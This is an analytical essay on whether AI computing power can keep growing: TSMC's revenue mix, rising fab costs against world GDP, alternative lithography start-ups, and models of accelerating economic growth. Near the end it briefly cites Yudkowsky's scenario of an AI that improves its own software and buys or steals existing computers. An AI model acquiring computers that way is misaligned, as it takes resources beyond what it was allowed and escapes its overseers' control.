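Extra spending on AI chips can pay for new manufacturing capacity or take existing capacity away from other products. Nobody publishes AI's share of leading-edge wafers. The nearest substitute is TSMC's "high-performance computing" category, which also includes ordinary server and PC processors. Its share of TSMC's revenue rose from 57% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, to 68% a year later, while total revenue rose from $33.1 billion to $46.7 billion.

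These figures allow a rough breakdown of the 2.5-fold growth.

| Source of growth | Yearly multiple | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's total sales | ×1.41 | 38% |
| A larger share of those sales for computing | ×1.19 | 19% |
| More performance per dollar | ×1.49 | 44% |
| Together | ×2.5 | 100% |

The three figures multiply to 2.5, but they are too rough to support such a neat result, since they cover different years and the computing category is broader than AI. The first row also overstates the growth in production. TSMC's manufacturing costs (revenue minus gross profit) rose 17%, from about $13.4 billion to $15.7 billion. Much of the 41% rise in sales came from higher prices and more profitable products, although TSMC also got more wafers out of its existing tools.

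Single quarters can look very different. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them than in the previous quarter. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled, so the average chip was also about 20% more powerful.

### Which sources of growth can run out?

Of the sources of growth in AI computing power, AI chips' share of wafers is closest to its limit. Computing already accounts for 68% of TSMC's sales. If it accounted for all of them, AI chips could gain at most another 1.5-fold this way, or about five months of growth at the current rate. AI chips are only part of the computing category, so they could also grow by displacing server and PC processors. But AI data centres need many of those processors, and TSMC has seen demand for them rise as AI agents spread.

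Spending has no fixed ceiling, but it can't outgrow the buyers' income indefinitely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If it kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would pass $8 trillion, roughly 7% of today's world output, in four years. Electricity use would grow about as fast as spending, because the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly constant.

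A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's for a while if the company takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year. This could speed up AI research at those companies even if the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, but their faster growth must also end before they use all the world's chips.

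The gains from better chips will run out at different times. Those from lower precision are nearly exhausted, since AI calculations have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits. Going from 4 bits to 1 would add only two more doublings, and few models would work well at that precision. Transistor density is still improving, but the next major node will raise it by about 20% rather than double it. Nobody knows how much more work designers can get from each transistor, but they have already made the largest change, a one-time switch from general-purpose graphics chips to ones built mainly for AI arithmetic.

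The remaining source of growth is making more wafers. Wafer output has no comparable ceiling, but it grows slowly. TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, which is fast because the node is new. A whole generation takes five to seven years to develop, build and bring to full production. If AI chips stopped improving and their share of wafers stopped rising, AI would need 2.5 times as many wafers every year to keep its computing power growing 2.5-fold. The cost of a fab would then matter much more than it has so far, because nearly all growth in computing power would have to come from building new factories.

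## Can fabs keep getting dearer, and could they be built more cheaply?

Fab costs could rise for decades before the world economy could no longer afford a fab, and the largest chipmakers are not limited by money in 2026. Several companies are working on cheaper ways to make advanced chips, but none has shown that its method works in volume production. Most of the proposals would replace lithography machines, which make up only about a fifth of the cost of a fab.

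### When would one fab cost all of world GDP?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI would transform the economy, partly by extrapolating the falling price of computing. A reader objected in a forum comment on her report that such extrapolations overlook Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip fab doubles every four years. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and began operating in 2020, when world GDP was about $85 trillion. If that trend continues and world GDP doubles every 25 years, one fab will cost as much as the world produces in a year by about 2080.

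World GDP in 2020 was 5,000 times the cost of the fab, a gap of 12.3 doublings. Each year the cost of a fab goes through a quarter of a doubling and GDP through a twenty-fifth, so the gap shrinks by 0.21 doublings (0.25 − 0.04). At that rate it closes in 12.3/0.21 ≈ 58.5 years, around 2079. In general,

years left = log₂(GDP / fab cost) / (1/fab doubling time − 1/GDP doubling time)

The commenter called this date an upper bound, because nobody can spend anywhere near all of GDP on fabs. If the ceiling is 1% of GDP, the cost of a fab reaches it in 2047.

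The comment also concluded that if fabs stayed at a constant share of the economy, their cost would rise about six times more slowly (25/4 ≈ 6), and the amount of computing a dollar buys would double about every 20 years instead of every 3.5. This assumes that expensive fabs caused the whole fall in the price of computing, which isn't true of recent AI chips, whose performance per dollar has risen mostly through better design. The comment's main point, that anyone who assumes Moore's law will continue should explain why Rock's law won't, is still fair.

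The dates depend heavily on the two doubling times. In this table, the last two rows price a fab of constant capacity.

| Assumption | Fab cost doubles every | World GDP doubles every | A fab costs 1% of GDP | A fab costs all of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comment | 4 years | 25 years | 2047 | 2079 |
| GDP grows 7% a year | 4 years | 10 years | 2058 | 2102 |
| GDP grows 15% a year | 4 years | 5 years | 2133 | 2266 |
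| Fab cost since 1971, after inflation | 5.7 years | 25 years | 2062 | 2111 |
| Fab cost since 2010, after inflation | 9.5 years | 25 years | 2106 | 2208 |
| Same capacity, trend since 2005, after inflation | 11.7 years | 25 years | 2143 | 2289 |
| Same capacity, trend since 1971, after inflation | 34 years | 25 years | Never | Never |

The original calculation mixes nominal and real growth. Fab costs double roughly every four years before adjusting for inflation, while world GDP doubles every 25 years after adjusting for it. Correcting this alone moves the final date from 2079 to 2111.

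Fab costs have risen more slowly since 2020 than the four-year doubling time implies. At that rate, a fab that cost $17 billion in 2020 would cost $48 billion in 2026. The actual figure is about $20 billion, or $28–30 billion if Bajarin is right about the cost of 50,000 wafer starts a month at 2 nm. World GDP has grown to roughly $120 trillion, so a fab now costs 0.017–0.025% of it, compared with 0.020% in 2020.

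A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. The $2 billion plants that Moore described in 1995 each cost about 0.0065% of that year's world GDP of $31 trillion. If a fab costs $20 billion today, its share of world GDP has doubled every 23 years and would reach 1% around 2160 at the same rate. If a fab costs $29 billion, the share would reach 1% around 2110.

### Why chipmakers can't simply build smaller fabs

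One reply to the comment was that output per fab has risen along with cost, so the cost per chip has stayed under control. If the largest fabs became unaffordable, chipmakers could build smaller ones and accept a somewhat higher cost per chip.

The original commenter, who worked in a related part of the chip industry, answered that fabs are indivisible. Suppose the world can afford two fabs in one decade, and by the next a fab costs 100 times as much relative to the economy and produces 100 times as much. The world could then afford only 0.02 of a fab, which would match the output of the earlier two if anyone could build it. Engineers might be able to build a plant for a fiftieth of the price, but it would produce far less than a fiftieth of the output.

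The light source of an EUV machine is the clearest example. A generator ejects droplets of molten tin about 25 micrometres wide. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger one turns it into plasma, which emits EUV light. The light does not simply fall in proportion to the laser's power, because a pulse too weak to turn the tin into plasma produces no EUV light, and the machine cannot print without it.

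This shows that a fab has a minimum size, but how much that matters depends on what the smallest useful fab would cost. Musk's planned research fab in Austin gives a rough idea. It would cost $3 billion, and each unit of its capacity would cost about 2.5 times as much as in a $20 billion fab. These are only round numbers that Musk gave investors. Still, a 2.5-fold penalty is a one-time loss of 1.3 doublings, and $3 billion is 0.0025% of world GDP, so small fabs could become far more expensive before the world couldn't afford one.

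The minimum rises as tools get more expensive. In 2021 ASML sold 42 EUV machines for about €150 million each, 2.5 times the price of its older deep-ultraviolet machines. Each EUV machine handled about 40% as many wafer passes a year, so each pass cost about six times as much.

Output per fab may also grow more slowly. Wafers have stopped getting larger, so another participant suggested stacking transistors in many layers. But each layer needs its own passes through the machines. A fab that can handle a million passes a year can finish 100,000 wafers that need ten passes each, but only 10,000 that need a hundred. If each pass has a 1% chance of ruining a chip, about 90% of chips survive ten passes and 37% survive a hundred. Makers of flash memory stack cells more than a hundred layers high, but those cells are far more regular than a processor's circuits. Until someone can make several layers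 of transistors in one pass, stacking will put more transistors on a chip without making each transistor much cheaper.

### Would rapid growth relax the limit?

Only the difference between the two growth rates matters in the formula. If world GDP also doubled every four years, the cost of a fab would stay at 0.02% of GDP. The argument therefore can't show that rapid growth is impossible, because it assumes slow growth.

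Someone has to pay for the fabs before the growth they make possible arrives, which could still cause trouble. But even if fab costs double every four years and world GDP doubles only every 25, a fab would cost less than 0.4% of world GDP in 2040. Investors who expect growth can also pay for fabs out of savings.

A better objection is that rapid progress might also make fab costs rise faster. VLSI Research's chart from the 1980s showed fab costs doubling every two nodes, so if new nodes arrived twice as often, costs would double in half the time. If GDP growth doubled too, a fab would cost as much as the whole world's GDP after the same number of nodes, but in half as many years. Rapid growth therefore relaxes the limit only if GDP growth speeds up by a larger factor than the arrival of new nodes.

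### How much the industry spends

Chipmakers pay for fabs mainly out of revenue, which is a much tighter limit than GDP. TSMC typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on plants and equipment, according to Conversable Economist, and 40–60% once research is included. Its 2026 budget for plants and equipment is a record in dollars, but at around 35% of revenue it is near the bottom of the usual range. In 1995 Moore feared that capital costs would grow faster than revenue, but at TSMC they haven't.

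Sacra's *Substrate targeting $100B wafer equipment market* quotes a forecast by the trade association SEMI that chipmakers worldwide would spend $110.8 billion on wafer-fab equipment in 2025, a little under 0.1% of world GDP. If tools make up 62–80% of a fab's cost, adding buildings would bring the total to $140–180 billion, or 0.12–0.15% of GDP.

This strengthens the original argument in one respect, because the world needs many fabs, and total spending on them would reach a ceiling of 1% of GDP long before the cost of a single fab did. If the industry kept building the same number of fabs while their cost doubled every four years, spending would reach that ceiling around 2039. If costs rose at the slower pace seen since 2010, it would do so around 2069. Those dates are close enough to matter for forecasts of AI, although the world might willingly spend more than 1% of GDP on making chips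 if they became much more useful.

### Fewer companies at the leading edge

The industry has responded to rising costs partly by consolidating. *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers at the 130 nm node and five at 22/20 nm. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the only three in the 2 nm class.

As the number of manufacturers falls, each can afford a bigger fab because it has a larger share of the market to pay for it. Foundries take this further by pooling orders from many chip designers. The designers' busy and slack periods partly cancel out, so the tools stay in use. But the industry has little room left to consolidate. Going from 20 companies to three multiplied the average market share by almost seven, while going from three to one could only triple it. A single manufacturer would also have little reason to pass on its savings.

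The Japanese company Rapidus is trying to reverse the trend. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) calls it the first new leading-edge chipmaker in decades. By July 2026 it had EUV equipment running in Hokkaido, a 2 nm prototype and about 60 potential customers, but none of them had committed to buying in volume. It aims to start production in 2027.

### Is money the limit now?

The largest chipmakers can afford more expensive fabs. An EUV machine that sells for $225 million can help produce more than $650 million worth of wafers in a year, according to *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025). Those wafers also need many other tools, so only part of that revenue goes towards paying for the machine, but the figures explain why TSMC can raise its spending and keep a gross margin of 66%. Samsung's capital spending also rose sharply in 2026, to $59 billion,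 according to Bits&Chips.

Customers want more chips than these companies can make. *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* (Liang, 2026) puts demand for the most advanced chips at several times the world's capacity.

Time and the supply of machines limit fab construction more than money does. ASML made 53 EUV machines in 2023, 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to *颠覆性技术有望改变未来五年尖端芯片制造方式* (刘, 2026). Each takes up to two years to build, and 250 engineers then need six months to install it, so an extra $20 billion would not get a chipmaker a working fab next year. If a fab needs 10–20 EUV machines, a year's production equips only two to five fabs.

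A newcomer such as Rapidus has to spend billions before it has a large customer, and large customers prefer a supplier that has already delivered. High fab costs therefore limit competition at the leading edge, which helps keep prices high, even though they don't stop TSMC from expanding.

### How much could cheaper lithography save?

If lithography machines were free, a $20 billion fab would still cost about $16 billion. Fab costs have doubled every seven years in recent decades, and at that pace the cost would return to $20 billion in a little over two years. But new lithography machines can save more than their own price if they print in one exposure what now takes several, because the fab then also needs fewer etching and deposition tools.

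### X-rays from particle accelerators

Substrate, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants to print chips with X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* describes how the light source works. Radio waves accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light. The electrons then pass between magnets of alternating direction, which make them wiggle and give off intense bursts of X-rays. Because most materials absorb X-rays, the mirrors must reflect them at very shallow angles.

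Substrate forecasts that by 2030 a leading-edge fab will cost $50 billion and a wafer $100,000, and it promises wafers for about $10,000. That would be a tenfold saving on the forecast price, but a cut of two-thirds from the reported $30,000 price of a 2 nm wafer. TSMC's margin alone could account for most of the $20,000 difference. At its average gross margin, a $30,000 wafer costs about $10,000 to make, although 2 nm wafers cost more than that while the process is new.

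Patel and colleagues also checked the company's claim that its wafers would cost half as much as existing ones. Their model of a 5 nm-class process gave a 25% saving under the most favourable assumptions, and they expected a similar result at 2 nm. They estimated that the machine would cost very roughly $40 million, a tenth of the price of a High-NA EUV machine.

The company has shown lines 12 nm wide with 13 nm gaps between their ends, printed in a single exposure, which is about as fine as High-NA EUV. Its alignment error between layers is 1.6 nm, worse than the 0.9 nm that ASML achieves across different machines. It is also hard to tell from laboratory images how many wafers a machine could print in an hour or how many of the chips would work.

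Shorter wavelengths also cause physical problems. Halving the wavelength doubles the energy of each photon, so the same dose of energy contains half as many photons. Random variation in the number that hit a feature grows by about 40% relative to the average (√2 ≈ 1.41), and more features fail to print. X-ray photons also release electrons that blur the pattern, and can damage transistors already on the wafer.

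Researchers at MIT made working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* notes that chipmakers have considered and rejected X-rays twice. But conventional lithography was still improving then, and X-rays may deserve a third look now that EUV machines are so expensive.

Outside opinion on Substrate is divided. Patel and colleagues had worked with the company since 2022 and heard from others that the machine was real, but they remained sceptical about volume production. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, was amazed by the press coverage for an almost unknown company with nothing for sale. Tom's Hardware reports that Fox Chapel Research attacked the technical claims and the founders' lack of experience with chips. According to 刘, nobody had shown by July 2026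 that X-ray lithography could be cheap and fast enough to sell.

Substrate plans to run its own fabs instead of selling its machine. Even if the machine works, a fab costs 200 times the $100 million the company has raised. EUV took 12 years to get from a demonstration machine in 2006 to mass production. In Patel and colleagues' best case, Substrate would take four years and reach mass production at the end of the decade.

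Two other American start-ups want to replace the light source. xLight, whose chairman is the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, plans to put a free-electron laser outside the fab and send its light to up to 20 ASML machines. The US government has put in $150 million, and xLight was raising another $350 million in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *xLight EUV bet*). Patel and colleagues expect only a modest gain, because other factors soon limit the benefit of brighter light, such as how fast the wafer can move and how hot the mirrors get. The design would also make fabs harder to scale down, since a small fab with two EUV machines would still need the whole laser.

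Inversion Semiconductor is at a much earlier stage. It fires a powerful laser into a gas to create plasma, in which electrons wiggle and emit light at close to X-ray wavelengths. It says chips could be made 15 times faster this way. By August 2026 it had $500,000 from investors and a $750,000 government award shared with a national laboratory, according to 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026). The laser is still about 30 metres long, and the company expects even a test machine to take several years to build.

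### Pressing the pattern into the wafer

Nanoimprint lithography stamps a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it with light. A machine covers part of the wafer with liquid resin and presses a patterned mask into it. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resin, then the machine lifts the mask off and moves to the next part. How fine the features can be depends on the mask's pattern rather than on a wavelength of light, so the machine needs neither EUV light nor elaborate mirrors.

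Canon has been developing nanoimprint lithography since 2004. Canon and Dai Nippon Printing, which makes the masks, suggest that it could cut lithography's power use by up to 90%, according to Tom's Hardware. That would save little money, since electricity for a whole fab costs perhaps $70 million a year. Imprinting also removes a baking step, but SemiAnalysis calculates that this saves less than 1% of the time and cost of making a wafer, and the method's drawbacks outweigh that saving.

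Canon (2024) announced that it was supplying a machine to a research consortium in Texas for experiments and prototypes. The machine prints lines 14 nm wide, fine enough for the 5 nm node. But seven years earlier, Canon (2017) had delivered the same model to Toshiba's memory business and described that as significant progress towards mass production.

Alignment is one reason. Canon specifies that its machine places one layer over another to within 4 nm. As a rule of thumb, that error should be no more than a tenth of the feature size, so 4 nm suits features of about 40 nm, not 14 nm. Defects are another reason, because the mask touches the wafer and can trap dirt or wear out. Canon's pilot machine of 2015–16 left about one defect per square centimetre, and a mask lasted for fewer than 100 wafers, according to Patsnap. By Gwennap's yield formula, 42% of 1 cm² chips would work at that defect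 rate, but only 2% of 8 cm² chips, the size of the pieces in Nvidia's latest processors. Canon has since improved the machines and raised their speed from 15 to 90 wafers an hour.

Nanoimprint may do better with simpler chips. Uko (2026), in *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*, reports that the Chinese company Prinano claims savings of 90% on chips that process light, which it makes on 200 mm wafers. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, describes doubts about Prinano's volumes and yields, and about whether the method would suit other kinds of chip.

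Canon is still investing in conventional machines. *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品* (辛, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Canon announced its first new dry argon-fluoride scanner in 24 years. These scanners use an older deep-ultraviolet technology.

### Drawing with electrons or atoms

An electron beam can draw fine patterns directly on a wafer without a mask, which saves money on small batches because a set of masks for an advanced chip is expensive. But the beam has to draw one spot at a time, and a 300 mm wafer has room for about 700 trillion spots 10 nm across. A beam that drew a billion spots a second would take eight days to draw one layer, while a conventional machine might take a minute.

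Matching that speed would take about 12,000 such beams. Electrons repel each other, so beams that run too close together push each other off course. According to Splitting Infinity, electron beams might eventually become the cheapest way to make the best chips, but they are far too slow today.

The developers of a Russian machine claim they can get round this by using many cathodes, the parts that emit electrons. TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world* reports that they expect to cut the time per wafer from two weeks to five minutes. At that speed, it would take five of their machines to match one that exposes 60 wafers an hour. By August 2026 they had built and tested the multicathode but not a complete machine, and they planned to build a prototype within three years.

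The Norwegian start-up Lace Lithography uses beams of helium atoms, which carry no charge and so don't repel each other in this way. According to 刘, atom-beam machines could cost a tenth as much as EUV machines, use a tenth of the energy and print features ten to a hundred times smaller. If they replaced all of a fab's lithography machines at a tenth of the price and the same speed, the fab would cost 18% less. Lace has raised $40 million and published a peer-reviewed paper on its method. It hopes to have machines in fabs by 2029, but hasn't yet shown that they can work at production speed.

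### Much smaller fabs

Japan's Minimal Fab project aims to shrink the whole factory. It uses wafers only half an inch (12.7 mm) across and machines about 30 cm wide. Sealed containers carry the wafers between machines, so the building doesn't need a cleanroom. The project aims to build a production line for about a thousandth of the price of a large fab, which would suit companies that need a few thousand sensors or specialised chips.

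The Minimal Fab line can't replace a leading-edge fab. It prints features many times larger than those on advanced chips, and a 300 mm wafer has more than 550 times the area of its half-inch wafers. Each of the two main pieces of silicon in Nvidia's latest processor is about 800 mm², six times the area of an entire half-inch wafer.

Atomic Semi, an American start-up, wants to build small fabs with tools it makes itself and to produce chips quickly in small numbers. Faster prototypes could greatly help chip designers, who now wait months to see whether a new design works. But neither Atomic Semi nor Minimal Fab is known to have made leading-edge chips in volume, and both give up the economies of scale that made transistors cheap to produce in large fabs.

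### Cheaper chips without cheaper fabs

Chips could also get cheaper once they stop improving, which Splitting Infinity predicts will happen in perhaps 30 years. Manufacturers everywhere would then catch up within about a decade, and competition would push prices down. Fabs would also last longer, because no newer process would make their tools obsolete. If the owner of a $20 billion fab could write it off over 20 years instead of five, the capital cost per wafer would fall from $6,667 to $1,667, excluding repairs. This fourfold reduction is larger than any saving from X-rays in Patel and colleagues' model, but it could happen only once.

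## What do growth models require for growth to keep accelerating?

Growth keeps accelerating only if the return on reinvestment keeps rising. A one-time fall in chip prices, such as from longer-lasting fabs, raises the growth rate once, and growth then stays exponential at the new rate. Economists disagree about whether returns would keep rising once machines do much of the world's work, because a single scarce input might hold back everything else.

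### Computers that pay for more computers

A simple model with invented numbers shows where the price of chips matters. Suppose the owners of AI computers spend part of the machines' earnings on buying more of them. Let C be the number of machines. Each costs p to buy and earns v a year after running costs, and a fraction δ of them wears out every year. If the owners reinvest a share s of the earnings, they spend s·v·C a year. That buys s·v·C/p machines, while δ·C machines wear out, so the stock grows at the rate

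g = s·v/p − δ

If a machine costs $10,000 and earns $6,000 a year, the owners reinvest half of those earnings in new machines, and a fifth of the machines wear out each year, then the stock of machines grows at g = 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 10% a year.

| Change to the example | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6.9 years |
| Price halves to $5,000 | 40% | 1.7 years |
| Earnings double to $12,000 | 40% | 1.7 years |
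| Owners reinvest everything | 40% | 1.7 years |
| Price rises 5% to $10,500 | 8.6% | 8.1 years |
| Price rises to $15,000 | 0% | Never |

C does not appear in the formula, so the stock grows by the same percentage every year, however large it gets, as long as v and p stay constant. Halving the price quadruples the growth rate, from 10% to 40%, because wear subtracts 20 percentage points in both cases. Growth then stays at 40% unless v or p changes again.

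Reinvesting more can't produce lasting acceleration either, because s, the share of earnings reinvested, can't exceed 1. Outside investors can add money for a while, but that money has to come from the rest of the economy. Lasting acceleration therefore requires v/p, the yearly earnings per dollar spent on machines, to keep rising.

The cost of a fab affects growth only through p. Doubling that cost would raise the price of an Nvidia GB300 by about 5% if TSMC and Nvidia kept their percentage margins. In the example, that would cut growth from 10% to 8.6%.

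The model has a threshold that resembles the claim that costs must fall before growth can accelerate. At a price of $15,000, the owners can only replace machines that wear out, and above that price the stock shrinks. But a price already below $15,000 doesn't have to fall for the stock to grow. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so high prices are not preventing growth now, although outside money pays for part of that growth.

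### Why rising returns lead to infinity

Now suppose the return rises with the number of machines, so that v/p = k·C^φ. If φ is 0.5, each doubling of the stock raises the return by 41% (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41). Leaving out wear for the moment,

dC/dt = s·k·C^(1+φ)

Dividing both sides by C^(1+φ) and integrating gives

C^(−φ) = C₀^(−φ) − φ·s·k·t

where C₀ is the stock at the start. For any φ above zero, the right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t* = 1/(φ·s·k·C₀^φ). C^(−φ) can only be zero if C is infinite, so the stock reaches infinity on that date.

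Wear delays the date without removing it, provided the stock is growing at the start:

t* = 1/(φ·δ) × ln[s·k·C₀^φ / (s·k·C₀^φ − δ)]

With the same starting numbers as before and φ = 0.5, the date is 11 years away.

| Machines (start = 1) | Years from the start | Growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 22% |
| 4 | 6.9 | 40% |
| 8 | 8.3 | 65% |
| 16 | 9.2 | 100% |
| 1,024 | 10.8 | 940% |
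| Infinitely many | 11.0 | – |

With φ = 0.1, it would take 55 years. If φ is negative, growth slows instead. At φ = −0.5, the stock stops growing at 2.25 times its original size.

Whether growth keeps accelerating depends heavily on whether φ is above zero. Making more machines can lower p, because manufacturers learn as they produce. Irwin and Klenow found a learning rate of about 20% for memory chips, and at that rate the price would fall by about a fifth each time output doubled. But more machines also compete for the same customers, which lowers v. If v falls by more than a fifth with each doubling, v/p falls and growth slows.

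Learning alone would probably not keep φ positive. For buyers to take twice as many machines after a price cut of only a fifth, the price elasticity of demand would have to be at least 3.1. Irwin and Klenow assumed 1.8, at which the price would have to fall by about a third. Something else, such as better software or AI that improves chip production, would also have to make each machine more useful or cheaper.

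### What stops it in practice

Ord proved that a loop with a minimum delay can't reach infinity in finite time. If the owners in the example reinvested once a year instead of continuously, they would have only about 13 times as many machines after 11 years, but more than 100,000 times as many after 17 years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman applies the same reasoning to new ideas, which take time to spread.

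Delays in chipmaking are much longer than a year, so a feedback loop that depends on new fabs would be slow even if every fab were cheap.

Customers' spending also limits growth. If the machines began by earning 0.1% of world output, they would earn all of it after a thousandfold increase at constant v, which takes less than 11 years in the example. After that, v would have to fall unless the whole economy grew along with the machines.

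Energy and raw materials could also run short. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up to his model, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed.

### Ten thousand years of accelerating growth

The world economy has already accelerated over a very long period, without any chips. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains this with a loop between people and ideas. Output depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land:

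output = A·P^α

Here α is less than 1, because each extra worker has less land to work with. Kremer assumes, following Malthus, that population grows until income per person falls to subsistence, so better technology increases the population without lastingly raising income per person. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Everyone can use an invention at once, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the population. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth. Kremer tested this against population estimates going back a million years, a few of which appear below.

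| Year | Population | Yearly growth until the next estimate | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.41% |

If the model were exact, the last column would be constant. It varies less than fourfold while population grows more than a thousandfold, though the full series also includes centuries when population stagnated or fell, such as the time of the Black Death. Kremer also found support for the model in societies that had no contact with each other, where those that started with more people developed technology faster.

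According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, which ended the pattern. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth can slow like this because people have fewer children once incomes are high enough. An earlier fit, made in 1960 by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, projected that population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they probably meant as a joke.

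Roodman used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, instead of population. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the growth rate rises with output Y:

growth rate = a·Y^B

This is the reinvestment model again, with B in place of φ. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), using data since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output would then raise the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling would take about two-thirds as long. He also added random shocks, partly to see whether they would make infinite output avoidable, but they hardly did. The median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

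Roodman explains the acceleration with a hypothetical economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. A generation of investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one, which triples each from 2 to 6 and multiplies output by nine. The generation after that multiplies output by 49.

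If technology improves at a fixed rate that investment can't change, growth settles to a steady pace. Robert Solow assumed fixed rates for both technology and labour in the standard growth model of the 1950s. Roodman concludes that this assumption makes growth steady in such models, and that growth naturally accelerates once people can invest in every input.

### Doubts about the historical fits

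The data on long-run world output are weak. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two serious attempts to estimate it. One of them, DeLong's *Estimating World GDP* (1998), takes its population figures from Kremer, and one of its two methods for estimating income before 1820 assumes a constant relationship between income per person and population growth. A curve fitted to such data is therefore largely a second fit to Kremer's population figures and adds little independent evidence.

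The curve also fits modern history imperfectly. Roodman compared each data point with what his model would have predicted from earlier ones. Output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low at all four points since 1990.

In the equation, without random shocks, an economy growing at rate g reaches infinite output in 1/(B·g) years. For that to happen in 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. By Roodman's figures, it only doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the equation gives a date of about 2069.

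A reader's comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argues that it is unsurprising when a growth model fits the past and then fails, because models of early growth usually do. Kremer changed his model when it stopped fitting the population data, and a model of world output could need a similar change.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a more specific explanation. New ideas get harder to find, so the population must grow exponentially for technology to keep growing at a constant rate. For example, if the number of new ideas is proportional to the number of researchers times the square root of the number of existing ideas, technology grows twice as fast as the population in the long run. Such models can explain why growth has not risen since 1880, but they also predict that growth would accelerate again if more output once again led to more people.

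For AI, the most important requirement is that extra output leads to more researchers, who then raise output further. This loop broke because rich societies stopped having more children as output grew. If machines can do research, output can buy more researchers again, at a price that depends on the unit cost of compute. Solomonoff's model, in which machines join the research community, describes the same loop.

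### Growth with machine workers

The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers can do any skilled work by running emulations of human brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports that the world economy in Hanson's model doubles within months.

For the number of machines in the reinvestment model to double every six months, each $10,000 machine would have to earn about $32,000 a year. A machine that did a skilled worker's job might well earn that at today's wages, until competition from other machines lowered those wages. If v/p then stayed constant, growth would be extremely fast but still exponential.

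Hanson estimated an even shorter doubling time by treating history as a series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last, instead of one smooth acceleration. According to Roodman, this model suggests that output will double in a matter of days in the next phase. It fits the industrial revolution better than a smooth curve does, but it extrapolates from only a few transitions and doesn't include a cause for the next one.

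Yudkowsky was more interested in machines that improve their own intelligence. He compared this self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, without claiming that intelligence behaves like uranium. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. In the first reactor the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If all the neutrons had emerged at once, with the same average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

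New fabs take years to add to growth. In Yudkowsky's fastest scenario, an AI improves its own software and buys or steals existing computers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". In his slowest, the returns to intelligence are low, and Intel stops building fabs because faster chips accomplish too little more than the old ones, not because fabs are too expensive.

### Why one scarce input can hold back the rest

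Extra software or research helps less if it needs hardware that isn't available. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers and the elasticity is 0.5, firms use about 5% more computing per researcher, so computing's share of their spending falls. If the elasticity is 2, they use about 20% more and the share rises.

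The usual formula for combining hardware H and research effort E is

output = (½·H^r + ½·E^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(H·E). The table shows how output changes from its starting value of 1 when research effort grows and hardware stays the same.

| Research effort | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
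| ×2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| ×10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| ×100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

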